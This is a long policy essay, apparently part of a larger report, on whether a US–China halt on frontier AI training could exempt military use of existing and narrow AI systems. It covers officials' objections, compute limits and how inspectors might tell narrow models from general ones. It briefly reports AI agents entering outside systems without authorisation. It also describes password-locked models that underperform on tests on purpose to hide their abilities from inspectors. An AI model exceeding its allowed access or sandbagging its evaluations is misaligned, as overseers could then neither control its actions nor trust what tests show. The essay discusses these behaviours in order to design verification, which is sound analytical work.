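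Governments could also add a few promises about military use to a halt, such as a ban on letting agents attack foreign networks without a human order for each target. Washington and Beijing have already accepted some limits of this kind, including the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons and the understanding about human involvement that Bessent described in November. Both are narrow, and neither requires inspections.

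Such promises would help most against the danger in Payne's games, where a person could still reject the advice, and less against an agent that ignores its limits. A rule that a human must approve each attack works only if the agent waits for approval, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered those outside systems without authorisation.

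## The case that armed forces would be allowed too little

A general who sees no harm in today's military AI could still reject a halt that lets armed forces use existing and narrow systems, because nobody would build them a better general-purpose model. Defence officials have mostly talked about slowing AI down in general, not about this design, so their objections to it have to be inferred from what they say they need.

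### American officials and the race

The main American document is an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed it on 9 January 2026. He calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and wants an "AI-first" force. He tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend). Scher and colleagues would stop training because nobody can be sure of alignment, whereas Hegseth accepts that uncertainty for the sake of speed.

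His order on "model parity" conflicts most directly with a halt. He writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He wants suppliers to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a main criterion for choosing them. A year into a halt, almost every general-purpose model in the department would be more than a year old.

Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth takes the race for granted. She adds that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is ahead, so the figures come from companies that profit from them. But the Pentagon opposed pauses before this administration. In May 2023 its chief information officer, John Sherman, said "No" to calls for a six-month pause (full remark in Demarest (2023), *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

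Officials repeated the point after Amodei's September essay. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race that the United States cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which cited Politico.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has been the most outspoken. He told reporters that the Pentagon needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", as Constantin noted. In November he warned that 535 legislators might write rules that "could kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). But in October he had threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against laboratories that do not cooperate with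 the government (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). He wants the executive branch to hold those powers, and a treaty would give some of them to foreign inspectors.

Some officers are more cautious. Admiral Bradley, who oversees the American military's most dangerous operations, said people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (KBSI's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*). His concern is about how AI is used, and an officer could share it without wanting to halt training.

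### Computing centres that a halt would idle

The Pentagon buys most of its advanced AI from commercial laboratories, but it also plans to train its own. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), presented to a House subcommittee in May, describes the plan. It lists three sizes of computing centre, and the limits drafted by Scher and colleagues would affect each size differently.

| Centre | Power | Purpose | Effect of the draft's limits |
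|---|---|---|---|
| National | 100 megawatts or more | Training the largest general-purpose models on classified data | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Regional | 10 megawatts or more | Fine-tuning models for one region, for example to recognise its military equipment or dialects | Banned above 10^23 FLOP, with approval needed from 10^22 |
| Mobile | Up to 1 megawatt | Analysing drone footage and intercepted signals in the field | Use is free, but larger units must sit in declared, monitored sites |

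An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100 megawatts would supply about 70,000 of them. At full speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four hours. A regional centre with a tenth of the power would take the same time to reach its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Even at realistic speeds, either centre could reach its limit within days.

The national centres could not do the job Stanley gave them under any halt that binds armed forces. The regional centres would lose much less if negotiators set a higher limit on further training. The mobile units would be hard to monitor. The draft requires monitoring above 16 H100s, and a unit at the top of Stanley's range could hold around 700, but an army would be unlikely to keep such a unit at a declared address during a war.

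A halt on frontier training could still allow much of what Meink wants to buy. He plans at least 500 uncrewed combat aircraft to accompany piloted ones by 2032, and thousands of one-way attack weapons for special forces (ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*). The software that flies them may well count as narrow AI.

### Chinese suspicions

Commentators in China tend to see the American debate as being about how best to hold China back. In September, Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quoted two of them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown proposal a way for capital to protect its interests.

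This suspicion has some basis. Amodei's essay also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that train models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. A reader in Beijing could reasonably ask whether the slowdown was meant to apply equally to both countries.

Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", as NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reported. He objected especially to American use of AI in drones and ballistic missiles. His position is compatible with a halt, which would also deny dominance to the United States. But Gao, Ma and Li do not speak for China's armed forces, and a state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so their remarks are weak evidence of what Chinese generals would accept.

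Reports of private conversations are a little more encouraging. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some Chinese officials have talked about forms of AI arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, told the newspaper that China will not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but seems more interested in discussing AI. He thinks Chinese officials recognise a gap in capability that may favour the United States. Xi's call at Shenzhen for coordination on safety is consistent with Medeiros's account, although Xi did not offer to limit training.

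### The summit in A Coruña

Both governments have also turned down much weaker commitments than a halt. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles. The United States and China did not, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and promised to share information about national oversight where security allowed.

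The United States, along with about 60 countries, had endorsed the texts of the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the new text. Several delegates instead blamed tension between Washington and its European allies.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma". Each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. The summit is only indirect evidence about a halt on training, because the declaration concerned how armies use AI, which the military permission would not restrict. The declaration also offered no way out of the dilemma, because it included no means of checking what anyone did.

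### The newest models

The most direct objection to limiting armed forces to existing and narrow AI is that the Pentagon needs the newest commercial models. In July 2026 the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then suspended the order within a month. In its account of the reversal, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency, which breaks and protects codes, argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

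That is a strong reason not to fall behind, and the United States would eventually fall behind in a unilateral halt. The reason mostly disappears if the halt is mutual. Hegseth wants new models so that American forces can update their software "faster than the enemy can adapt". If the enemy's models have also stopped improving, a two-year-old model is less of a handicap, because a network's attackers and defenders would both have old tools.

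But a mutual halt would freeze the two sides at different levels. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. Beijing would be agreeing to stay second in general-purpose models, and inspections could not remove that objection. Washington might like the arrangement for the same reason. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy abilities from the publicly released models the Pentagon relies on. Strict limits on further training would slow that copying, so the American lead could last longer under a halt than in a race.

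American officials would also complain that their country was losing some of its advantages. Hegseth lists computing power, model innovation, capital markets and combat data among them, and a halt would make innovation and capital matter less. Armies would compete more on how widely they used existing models and how many machines they could build. Experts consulted for *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026) credit China with an advantage in manufacturing capacity. Michael has admitted that the war in Ukraine caught the United States "flat-footed" on drones. He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year (Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*).

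Supply would also be a problem, even if a rival signed the halt. Stanley told Congress that the department should use commercial innovation rather than try to outspend it, noting that the leading laboratories raised over $120 billion in 2025. Investors provided that money largely in the hope of better models, and if they lost interest, the Pentagon might have to pay much more to keep the old ones running. It would also have fewer ways to replace a supplier. In March 2026 Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic (Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). The department has since moved most of that work to other companies, but under a halt it could choose only among companies that already had a good model.

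### The fear that a rival would cheat

Stanley's phrase "unilateral disarmament" does not describe a mutual halt. Bessent's objection, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", doesn't apply to one either, unless he also means that China would break a promise to pause. That objection applies to any agreement, and its strength depends on how quickly inspectors could detect a violation and how much progress the violator could make before then.

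ChinaTalk's analysis bears on the second point, although it is about a slowdown and not a full halt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that China lags by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks helps Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half months. ChinaTalk concludes that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

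These estimates rest on scarce data, and ChinaTalk notes that answers vary a good deal. They also assume that American laboratories keep advancing. If those laboratories stopped altogether for several years, Chinese ones would have time to close even a 13-month gap, so an official could accept the estimates and still refuse a unilateral halt. The estimates do suggest that a secret Chinese project would start behind and with few chips, which would give inspectors some time.

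Beijing has more to fear on this point. The Pentagon is planning national centres, on military land and with classified data, that could exceed the draft's training limit in an afternoon. Chinese planners would want to know what was running there before stopping anything themselves.

### What talks and inspections would reveal

A mutual halt raises more serious worries about secrecy than a unilateral one, because verifying it requires each side to open its data centres to some extent. Unnamed insiders told The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, that Beijing suspects American safety initiatives are meant to expose its capabilities and weaknesses. Svab repeats the claim. The sourcing is poor, but the suspicion is plausible, because negotiators cannot agree on limits without discussing what each side can do.

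In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that serve few other purposes, so inspectors can watch those and ignore the rest of the economy. Military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into military and commercial secrets to learn anything useful. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone".

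One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting it. Leading states and companies would form a cartel that required military systems to have distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Hegseth's strategy works against this. If soldiers receive the same models as the public within 30 days of public release, military systems become harder to distinguish from civilian ones. A halt on training needs no such distinction, because it applies to everyone's large training runs.

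Checking those runs would still reveal to a rival where the chips are. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war with Iran. An army could see a list of declared sites as a target list. The objection is weak for a 100-megawatt centre with its own power plant, which satellites can find anyway. It is much stronger for small mobile units, so negotiators might have to exempt them and accept that some chips would go uncounted.

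### The prospect of a decisive lead

Some strategists expect the first state to build much stronger AI to gain a lead that nobody else could overcome, often called a decisive strategic advantage. As an example, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people. He said this could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). In a later talk he warned that countries might rush to be first, raising the risk of instability and miscalculation, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

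For a government that believes a decisive lead is possible, stopping alone would be reckless. A mutual halt is harder to assess, because the same belief implies that stopping the rival would be valuable and being cheated would be disastrous. A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare. Let W be what a state gains from a decisive lead and L what it loses if its rival gets one. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning an open race, and that under a halt each side faces a 5% chance that the other cheats and wins.

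For the United States, racing is worth 0.8W − 0.2L and the halt is worth −0.05L, so racing looks better if W is more than about a fifth of L. For China, racing is worth 0.2W − 0.8L, so racing looks better only if W is nearly four times L. The percentages are invented, but whichever side expects to win has less reason to sign. That may help explain why Medeiros finds Chinese officials interested in limits while Stanley insists that American companies will stay ahead. Inspections would also have to be reliable, because on these terms the United States would gain nothing by signing if it thought cheating would succeed one time in five.

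The calculation leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of its own system, which makes racing worse for both. It also assumes that a decisive lead is possible, which James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts. He argues that no AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop all of them in flight, because nobody could test such a plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks. Even a state with an enormous lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, W is much smaller than the race's supporters think. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons.

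But leaders may not believe Fearon. Karl Mueller points out in the collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect, so a government might attack a rival's AI project to prevent a breakthrough that was never possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could be useful. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power refrains from a destabilising AI project because it knows that rivals could sabotage it, for example by cyberattack. This would need no treaty, and armed forces could keep all their other AI.

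*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that threats to sabotage AI projects could stop AI progress permanently, though they might slow it for a while. The threats could also become more dangerous with time, because if laboratories protected their projects well against hackers, only the threat of missile attack would be left. A verified halt would give leaders evidence about a rival's progress, so they would not have to guess. That evidence would have to come from inside the classified centres that the Pentagon and its rivals least want to open.

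## Can a narrow military system be told from a general one?

Inspectors who got inside a classified data centre would still need a rule for deciding whether a system there was narrow. The draft by Scher and colleagues mostly avoids the need for one, because it limits training runs by size, whatever their purpose. Letting armed forces train narrow systems would make such a rule necessary, because a ministry would gain from calling a new general-purpose model a targeting aid.

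A narrow system is usually defined as one that was built for a single task or domain and can do little outside it. A large language model that an army fine-tunes to summarise intelligence reports meets the first condition but not the second, since it can still write software or explain chemistry. People who fear losing control of AI care more about the second condition, because the danger they describe depends on what a system can do.

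It also matters whether the definition applies to a model or to the product around it. A targeting program might only let an officer click on a map but run on a general-purpose model. The model is still general, because anyone with a copy can connect it to a different program. The EU's AI Act likewise classes a model as general-purpose by what it can do, however its developer sells it. The distinction matters mainly when a ministry wants to train a new model, since this kind of halt leaves armed forces free to use existing ones.

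Drafters could draw the line by training compute, declared purpose, type of training data, tests outside the task, or a list of approved techniques.

### Training compute

Inspectors compare the developer's advance estimate of the FLOP in a training run with what the chips do during it, without needing to see any classified images. The figures below, mostly from Epoch AI, help show whether FLOP counts separate narrow systems from general ones. The AlphaFold 2 figure is a rough calculation from the size and length of its training run.

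| Training compute in FLOP | Narrow systems | General-purpose models and systems built on them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | AlphaFold 2 (protein structures), about 3 × 10^21; ResNeXt-101 (image recognition), 8.7 × 10^21 | GPT-2, 1.9 × 10^21; Gato, 4.0 × 10^21 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Noisy Student (image recognition), 2.6 × 10^22; OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2), 6.7 × 10^22 | π0.5 (robot control), 6.1 × 10^22 |
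| 10^23 to 10^24 | AlphaStar (the video game StarCraft II), 1.1 × 10^23; AlphaGo Zero (the board game Go), above 10^23 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23; RT-2 (robot control), 5.7 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 | ESM3 (proteins) | PaLM-SayCan (robot planning), 2.5 × 10^24; GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 |

Training compute loosely tracks generality. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 69 were language models, five combined language with images, and only seven were trained without any text.

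The exceptions matter, though, because some resemble systems an army might want. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned to command units against human opponents. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, could only play Go. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the protein model of that name took more than 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would ban a run like it unless the coalition granted an exception. DeepMind's Gato, by contrast, was a general model, though weak by today's standards. It could play video games, caption images and move a robot arm, and it needed less than half the compute at which the draft starts monitoring.

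Whether anyone has to define "narrow" depends on where the training limit is set. Aguirre illustrates his proposal with a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Every system in the table would be under that limit, and GPT-4 would be well under it. An army could then train its narrow systems without special permission, but it could also train general models far larger than GPT-4. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would cover large image recognisers, so armies would ask for an exemption and somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

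The drafters also have to specify which computation counts toward a model's total. Epoch AI gives PaLM-SayCan the same training compute figure as PaLM, the language model inside it, because nearly all the computation went into PaLM. If a rule counted only the new training, an army could adapt a very large model and report only a small training run. Scher and colleagues address this by setting separate limits on post-training. Aguirre would add the compute of any larger model whose outputs served as training data, but would leave out discarded trial models.

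Self-play also makes training compute hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaZero, which mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, took 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the figure for AlphaGo Zero. Better algorithms are unlikely to explain a gap that large. It probably comes from whether each estimate counts the compute for the games the system played against itself to produce training data. The same ambiguity would arise if an army trained a manoeuvre planner on simulated battles, so a treaty would have to specify whether the compute used for simulation counts.

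Outsiders can only estimate these numbers roughly. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate within a factor of three and its most speculative within a factor of thirty. A run speculatively estimated at 10^23 FLOP could therefore fall below the draft's monitoring limit or be large enough for the draft to ban. Inspectors with access to the chips could make more accurate estimates. A foreign intelligence agency studying a secret military system would probably be less accurate than Epoch AI, which can often start from a published paper.

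### Declared purpose

Exemptions for narrow AI usually start from a system's purpose. Scher and colleagues, for example, would allow self-driving cars. An owner could state a system's purpose before training begins, but that statement alone is weak evidence that the system is narrow. "Decision support for a regional command" describes a spreadsheet and a frontier model equally well. Even an honest description may not help, since planning a campaign draws on law, engineering, medicine, weather and several languages.

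A declaration is more useful as a claim to compare with the other evidence. A navy that says it is training a sonar classifier has also committed itself to certain kinds of data and output and a plausible amount of training compute. If similar classifiers took 10^21 FLOP and this one takes 10^23, the navy has to explain the difference. It would also be easier to punish a navy for a provably false declaration than for training a system whose generality is disputed.

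### Type of training data

Inspectors could examine a system's training data by reviewing samples before the run and checking during it that the developer uses the same data. A model trained only on aerial photographs cannot draft orders or write software, however large it is, and limits on compute don't account for this.

The 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, is a precedent for singling out narrow models by their training data. It set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, instead of 10^26, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. Officials used the type of data to require reports on narrow models that worried them, whereas a military permission would use it to exempt narrow models from the halt. Both rules depend on what "mainly" means. Rahman and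 colleagues list Galactica, which was trained on both ordinary language and biology, under both headings.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a broader case for looking at data. It notes that developers of most well-known commercial models do not publish their training compute, and that some models below the American threshold are already capable enough for harmful uses. But an army's data are harder to inspect than a company's. An inspector checking a recogniser might only need to confirm that the files are images and look at a few harmless ones, but checking an intelligence model would require reading intercepted messages.

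The criterion fails if a model is trained from scratch on enough of those intercepted calls and emails and nothing else. The model would have a single source and a single purpose, but it would learn language and general knowledge much as a commercial one does, because people write and talk about everything.

A developer can also bring in general abilities indirectly, by training on text that a general-purpose model has written. Aguirre's counting rule would catch that, but it would be harsh on a recogniser. If a large general model had labelled the training photographs, the rule would add that model's compute to the recogniser's total, even though the recogniser could only draw boxes around vehicles.

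### Tests outside the task

The most direct way to check the second part of the definition is to test the system on unrelated tasks. The coalition's technical body, or inspectors from both sides, would run the tests after training, and perhaps at intervals during a long run.

Such tests need not expose many secrets. A tester can ask a model built for intelligence analysis to fix a computer program or solve a physics problem without learning any of the army's intelligence. The tester does need direct access to the model, because the software around it may block every question outside its task. Giving that access is still easier for an army to accept than handing over the training data.

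Test results come late, however, when the owner already has a finished model. An owner acting in bad faith could also train the model to do badly on tasks unrelated to its military purpose unless the user enters a password. Researchers have built such models to study the problem. A tester could look for hidden abilities by briefly training a copy on one of these tasks, since a model that already has the ability should learn the task quickly. That would require time, chips and a copy of the model, and most defence ministries would resist handing over a copy.

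Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on how many skills make a model general, and any cut-off would be a matter of judgement. A recogniser that takes in pictures and returns coordinates is easy to classify as narrow because nobody can ask it questions. A model that answers questions about maintenance manuals is harder to classify because it might also do a little mathematics and write passable poems.

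### A list of approved techniques

Before a monitored run, inspectors would check the training code against the approved list that the draft by Scher and colleagues requires. They would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that someone had done banned research.

This check protects an army's data better than most, because the code can be kept separate from the images and reports. But it does not show whether a system is narrow, because a developer could train a language model and a sonar classifier by the same standard method, and both would pass. The list limits how quickly AI in general improves, and would have to be combined with another criterion to separate narrow systems from general ones.

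The list could also exclude narrow systems. A new method for recognising camouflaged vehicles might be useful for nothing else, but an army would still have to reveal it to get approval. An army that refused could use the method only in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which inspectors do not check.

### Six military systems

The table applies all five criteria to systems that armed forces are likely to want. It assumes the ministry trains the first two from scratch with less than 10^22 FLOP and builds the other four on general-purpose models. The compute column includes the compute used to train those general-purpose models.

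| System | Training compute | Declared purpose | Training data | Tests outside the task | Approved techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's target recogniser, trained on imagery | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Allowed if the method is standard |
| Logistics optimiser | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Allowed if the method is standard |
| Language model fine-tuned on classified reports | General | Narrow | General | General | Allowed if the method is standard |
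| Campaign-planning agent | General | Unclear | General | General | Depends on the list |
| Cyber-operations agent | General | Narrow | General | General | Depends on the list |
| Robot-control model built on a vision-language model | Unclear, often 10^22 to 10^24 | Narrow | Mixed | Unclear | Allowed if the method is standard |

The criteria give the same result for the recogniser and the optimiser, which the draft would not restrict anyway because their training runs are small. Even these systems could become more general. Some newer recognisers combine images with language, so an operator can type a description of a vehicle and have the drone look for it. Such a recogniser starts from a model that has learned the meanings of thousands of words, and it would score as more general on data and on tests.

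The language model, the planner and the cyber agent would each be narrow under the purpose criterion, because a ministry can describe the system's military job in a sentence, but each would fail the checks on data and outside abilities. The cyber agent is perhaps the most worrying of the three for a supporter of the halt. It has to read and write programs well to find flaws in other people's software, and that skill is also a large part of AI research. It might therefore help its owner build the systems that the halt is meant to prevent.

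Robot control is the hardest case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that robotics laboratories use small vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to interpret commands and scenes, and then concentrate on scaling up their own models with their own data. Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robots that handle objects typically take about 1% of the compute of frontier models. Both findings suggest that an army could keep improving its robots without frontier training.

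Whether a robot model built from a language model is narrow depends on how much of the original model's general ability remains after the robot training. Google DeepMind trained RT-2 to produce arm movements in the same format as words, and kept training it on questions about images, so it could still answer them. Another robot might use a language model only to interpret orders and leave everything else to a separate controller. A tester would probably find the second robot much less capable outside its job, although both might be able to load the same truck.

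A workable clause would therefore need to combine several criteria. It might let an army train a system up to a fixed size, provided that the training data match the declared purpose and the finished system fails a short set of unrelated tasks. The recogniser and the optimiser would qualify, and some robot controllers might. The other three would not, so they would be limited to what the halt allows for existing models, including any further training.

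### How the European Commission defined general-purpose models

The closest legal attempt to separate narrow AI from general AI is the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published on 18 July 2025. They were meant to give developers legal certainty before the EU's rules for these models began to apply on 2 August, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, because the AI Act excludes them, but they are still a useful test of whether officials can write a workable definition.

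The AI Act requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission wanted a test that companies could apply more easily, so it chose two indicators: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and an ability to produce language as text or audio, or to turn text into images or video. According to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, developers use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) and other comparisons note that the threshold rose from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation version.

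PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists the Commission's eight reference models, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The one that took the least compute is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the one that took the most is a language model with only one billion, so size and compute are only loosely related. The 3.8-billion-parameter model is below the Commission's own compute threshold, although a language model of that size could probably do many different things.

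The Commission allowed for such cases by making the signs indicative. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or enlarging images, and that a model below it may still qualify if it shows enough generality. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling as another narrow example and points out that the guidelines never define significant generality. Cases that the two signs don't settle therefore depend on an undefined phrase.

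Of the six military systems, the recogniser and the optimiser would count as narrow under the Commission's approach, and the three language-based systems would count as general-purpose. A robot-control model might count as either. A test of outputs would classify RT-2 as general-purpose because it can still produce text, but it might classify a robot model that outputs only movements as narrow.

The vagueness of the Commission's rule would do more harm in a halt than it does in the EU. A European company that misjudges its model faces extra paperwork and perhaps a fine, and it can ask the regulator for guidance. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a ministry that misjudged its model could lose access to its chips or, in the worst case, face an attack on its data centre. Two rival governments would also have to agree on every borderline system, with no court to settle disputes. They would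 probably want a firmer rule than the Commission's, even if it misclassified more systems. For example, they could ban any new military model above 10^23 FLOP that produces language, regardless of its stated purpose.

### When research on one application improves general methods

Even a system that everyone agrees is narrow can lead to better general-purpose models, because its developers may discover a training method that works elsewhere. In 2017, for example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a better way to translate text, and an inspector might reasonably have classed translation as a single application. The same year, OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that it had tested on simulated robots and Atari games and later used in training ChatGPT.

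Ideas from general models can also improve narrow ones. *Biological Molecules as Language* describes how ESMFold2, a model of protein structures, improves on the design of AlphaFold 3 with insights from large language models. A halt that froze work on language models would deprive narrow systems, including military ones, of some of those ideas.

The treaty text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, therefore classifies research by its effect on methods, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. It restricts improvements to frontier methods even if they only make AI more efficient to develop or use. The treaty's research division could ban restricted work or only monitor it, and could revise the categories later. The transformer would probably have counted as restricted under this test once someone noticed that it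 worked for more than translation, so the test depends on someone noticing such uses in time.

Some military engineering would be restricted even though its purpose is narrow. A drone maker may want to run an existing language model on a small, low-power chip. A better technique for doing that would be restricted because it makes AI more efficient to use, and a better chip would fall under a separate restriction on AI hardware. The text also restricts research into forms of AI other than machine learning, which might cover a new kind of hand-written planning software for logistics, even though it involves no training. The division could approve such projects case by case, but a defence ministry would first have to describe them to foreigners.

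A new training method could most easily go unnoticed in work below 10^22 FLOP. An army laboratory that trains hundreds of small recognisers has good reason to look for ways to train them with less compute, and it would not have to report those runs. If it found a much better method and classified it, keeping the method out of published papers would slow general progress. But the army would have a secret way to get more out of every FLOP, which would matter most if it later broke the agreement and started a large run.

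Experience in biology suggests that armies could improve many narrow systems without new methods. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models and concludes that the amount and quality of data hold the field back more than compute does. About one in five of the models is a fine-tuned version of an existing one. If data also matters more than compute for sonar or aerial imagery, an army could make much of its progress by collecting better recordings and photographs and training on them with methods already on the approved list. Permitting this would suit a halt better than granting a general right to do research on any military application. Nobody outside the armed forces can say how far the comparison holds, because the relevant datasets are classified.

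## How much can an existing model improve without a banned training run?

During a halt, armies could keep improving their narrow systems with better data. They could also improve the general-purpose models they already had without a frontier training run, by training them a little further, letting them work longer on each question, or connecting them to better software. If the gains to general-purpose models are small, allowing military use would leave armies with roughly the AI they had when the halt began, but if they are large, armies could slowly reach the capabilities that the halt's supporters wanted to prevent.

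### Which models count as existing

Once Scher and colleagues' agreement enters into force, any further training of an existing model counts as post-training, which is capped at 10^23 FLOP per run. This seems to cover unfinished models too, so a laboratory halfway through a huge run on that day could keep the partly trained model but could not complete the run.

Developers who know when a ban will start have a reason to train new models before then. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes that the draft agreement would take effect in one to two years, which is long enough to train at least one more generation of models. Peter Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that states expecting a ban could also stockpile chips to hide some computing power from inspectors.

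Negotiators could remove the incentive to rush training before a ban by choosing an earlier cutoff date, such as the day talks began. States would then have to delete whatever they had trained since, and none could prove to a rival that it had done so. During training, developers spread copies of a model over many chips and save intermediate versions. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

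The cut-off rule treats released and unreleased models alike, so a government could start the halt with a laboratory's strongest internal model, which its rivals had never tested. It could also secretly train a model after the cut-off and claim that it predated the cut-off. A register of models would make that harder. On the cut-off date, each state could deposit a digital fingerprint of every large model. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file that reveals nothing about its contents. Any further training changes the code, so owners would have to register each new version. The register that Scher and colleagues require covers chips, and their transfer rules cover chips and chipmaking equipment. A state could apparently give its models to allies, including those that had never trained a frontier model.

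### Existing models that can do AI research

Laboratories have published measurements of AI-led research that make it harder to rely on Scher and colleagues' judgement of August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

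The laboratories measured their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. People supervised that work, and OpenAI's researchers still choose what to study. There is less independent evidence, and it is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

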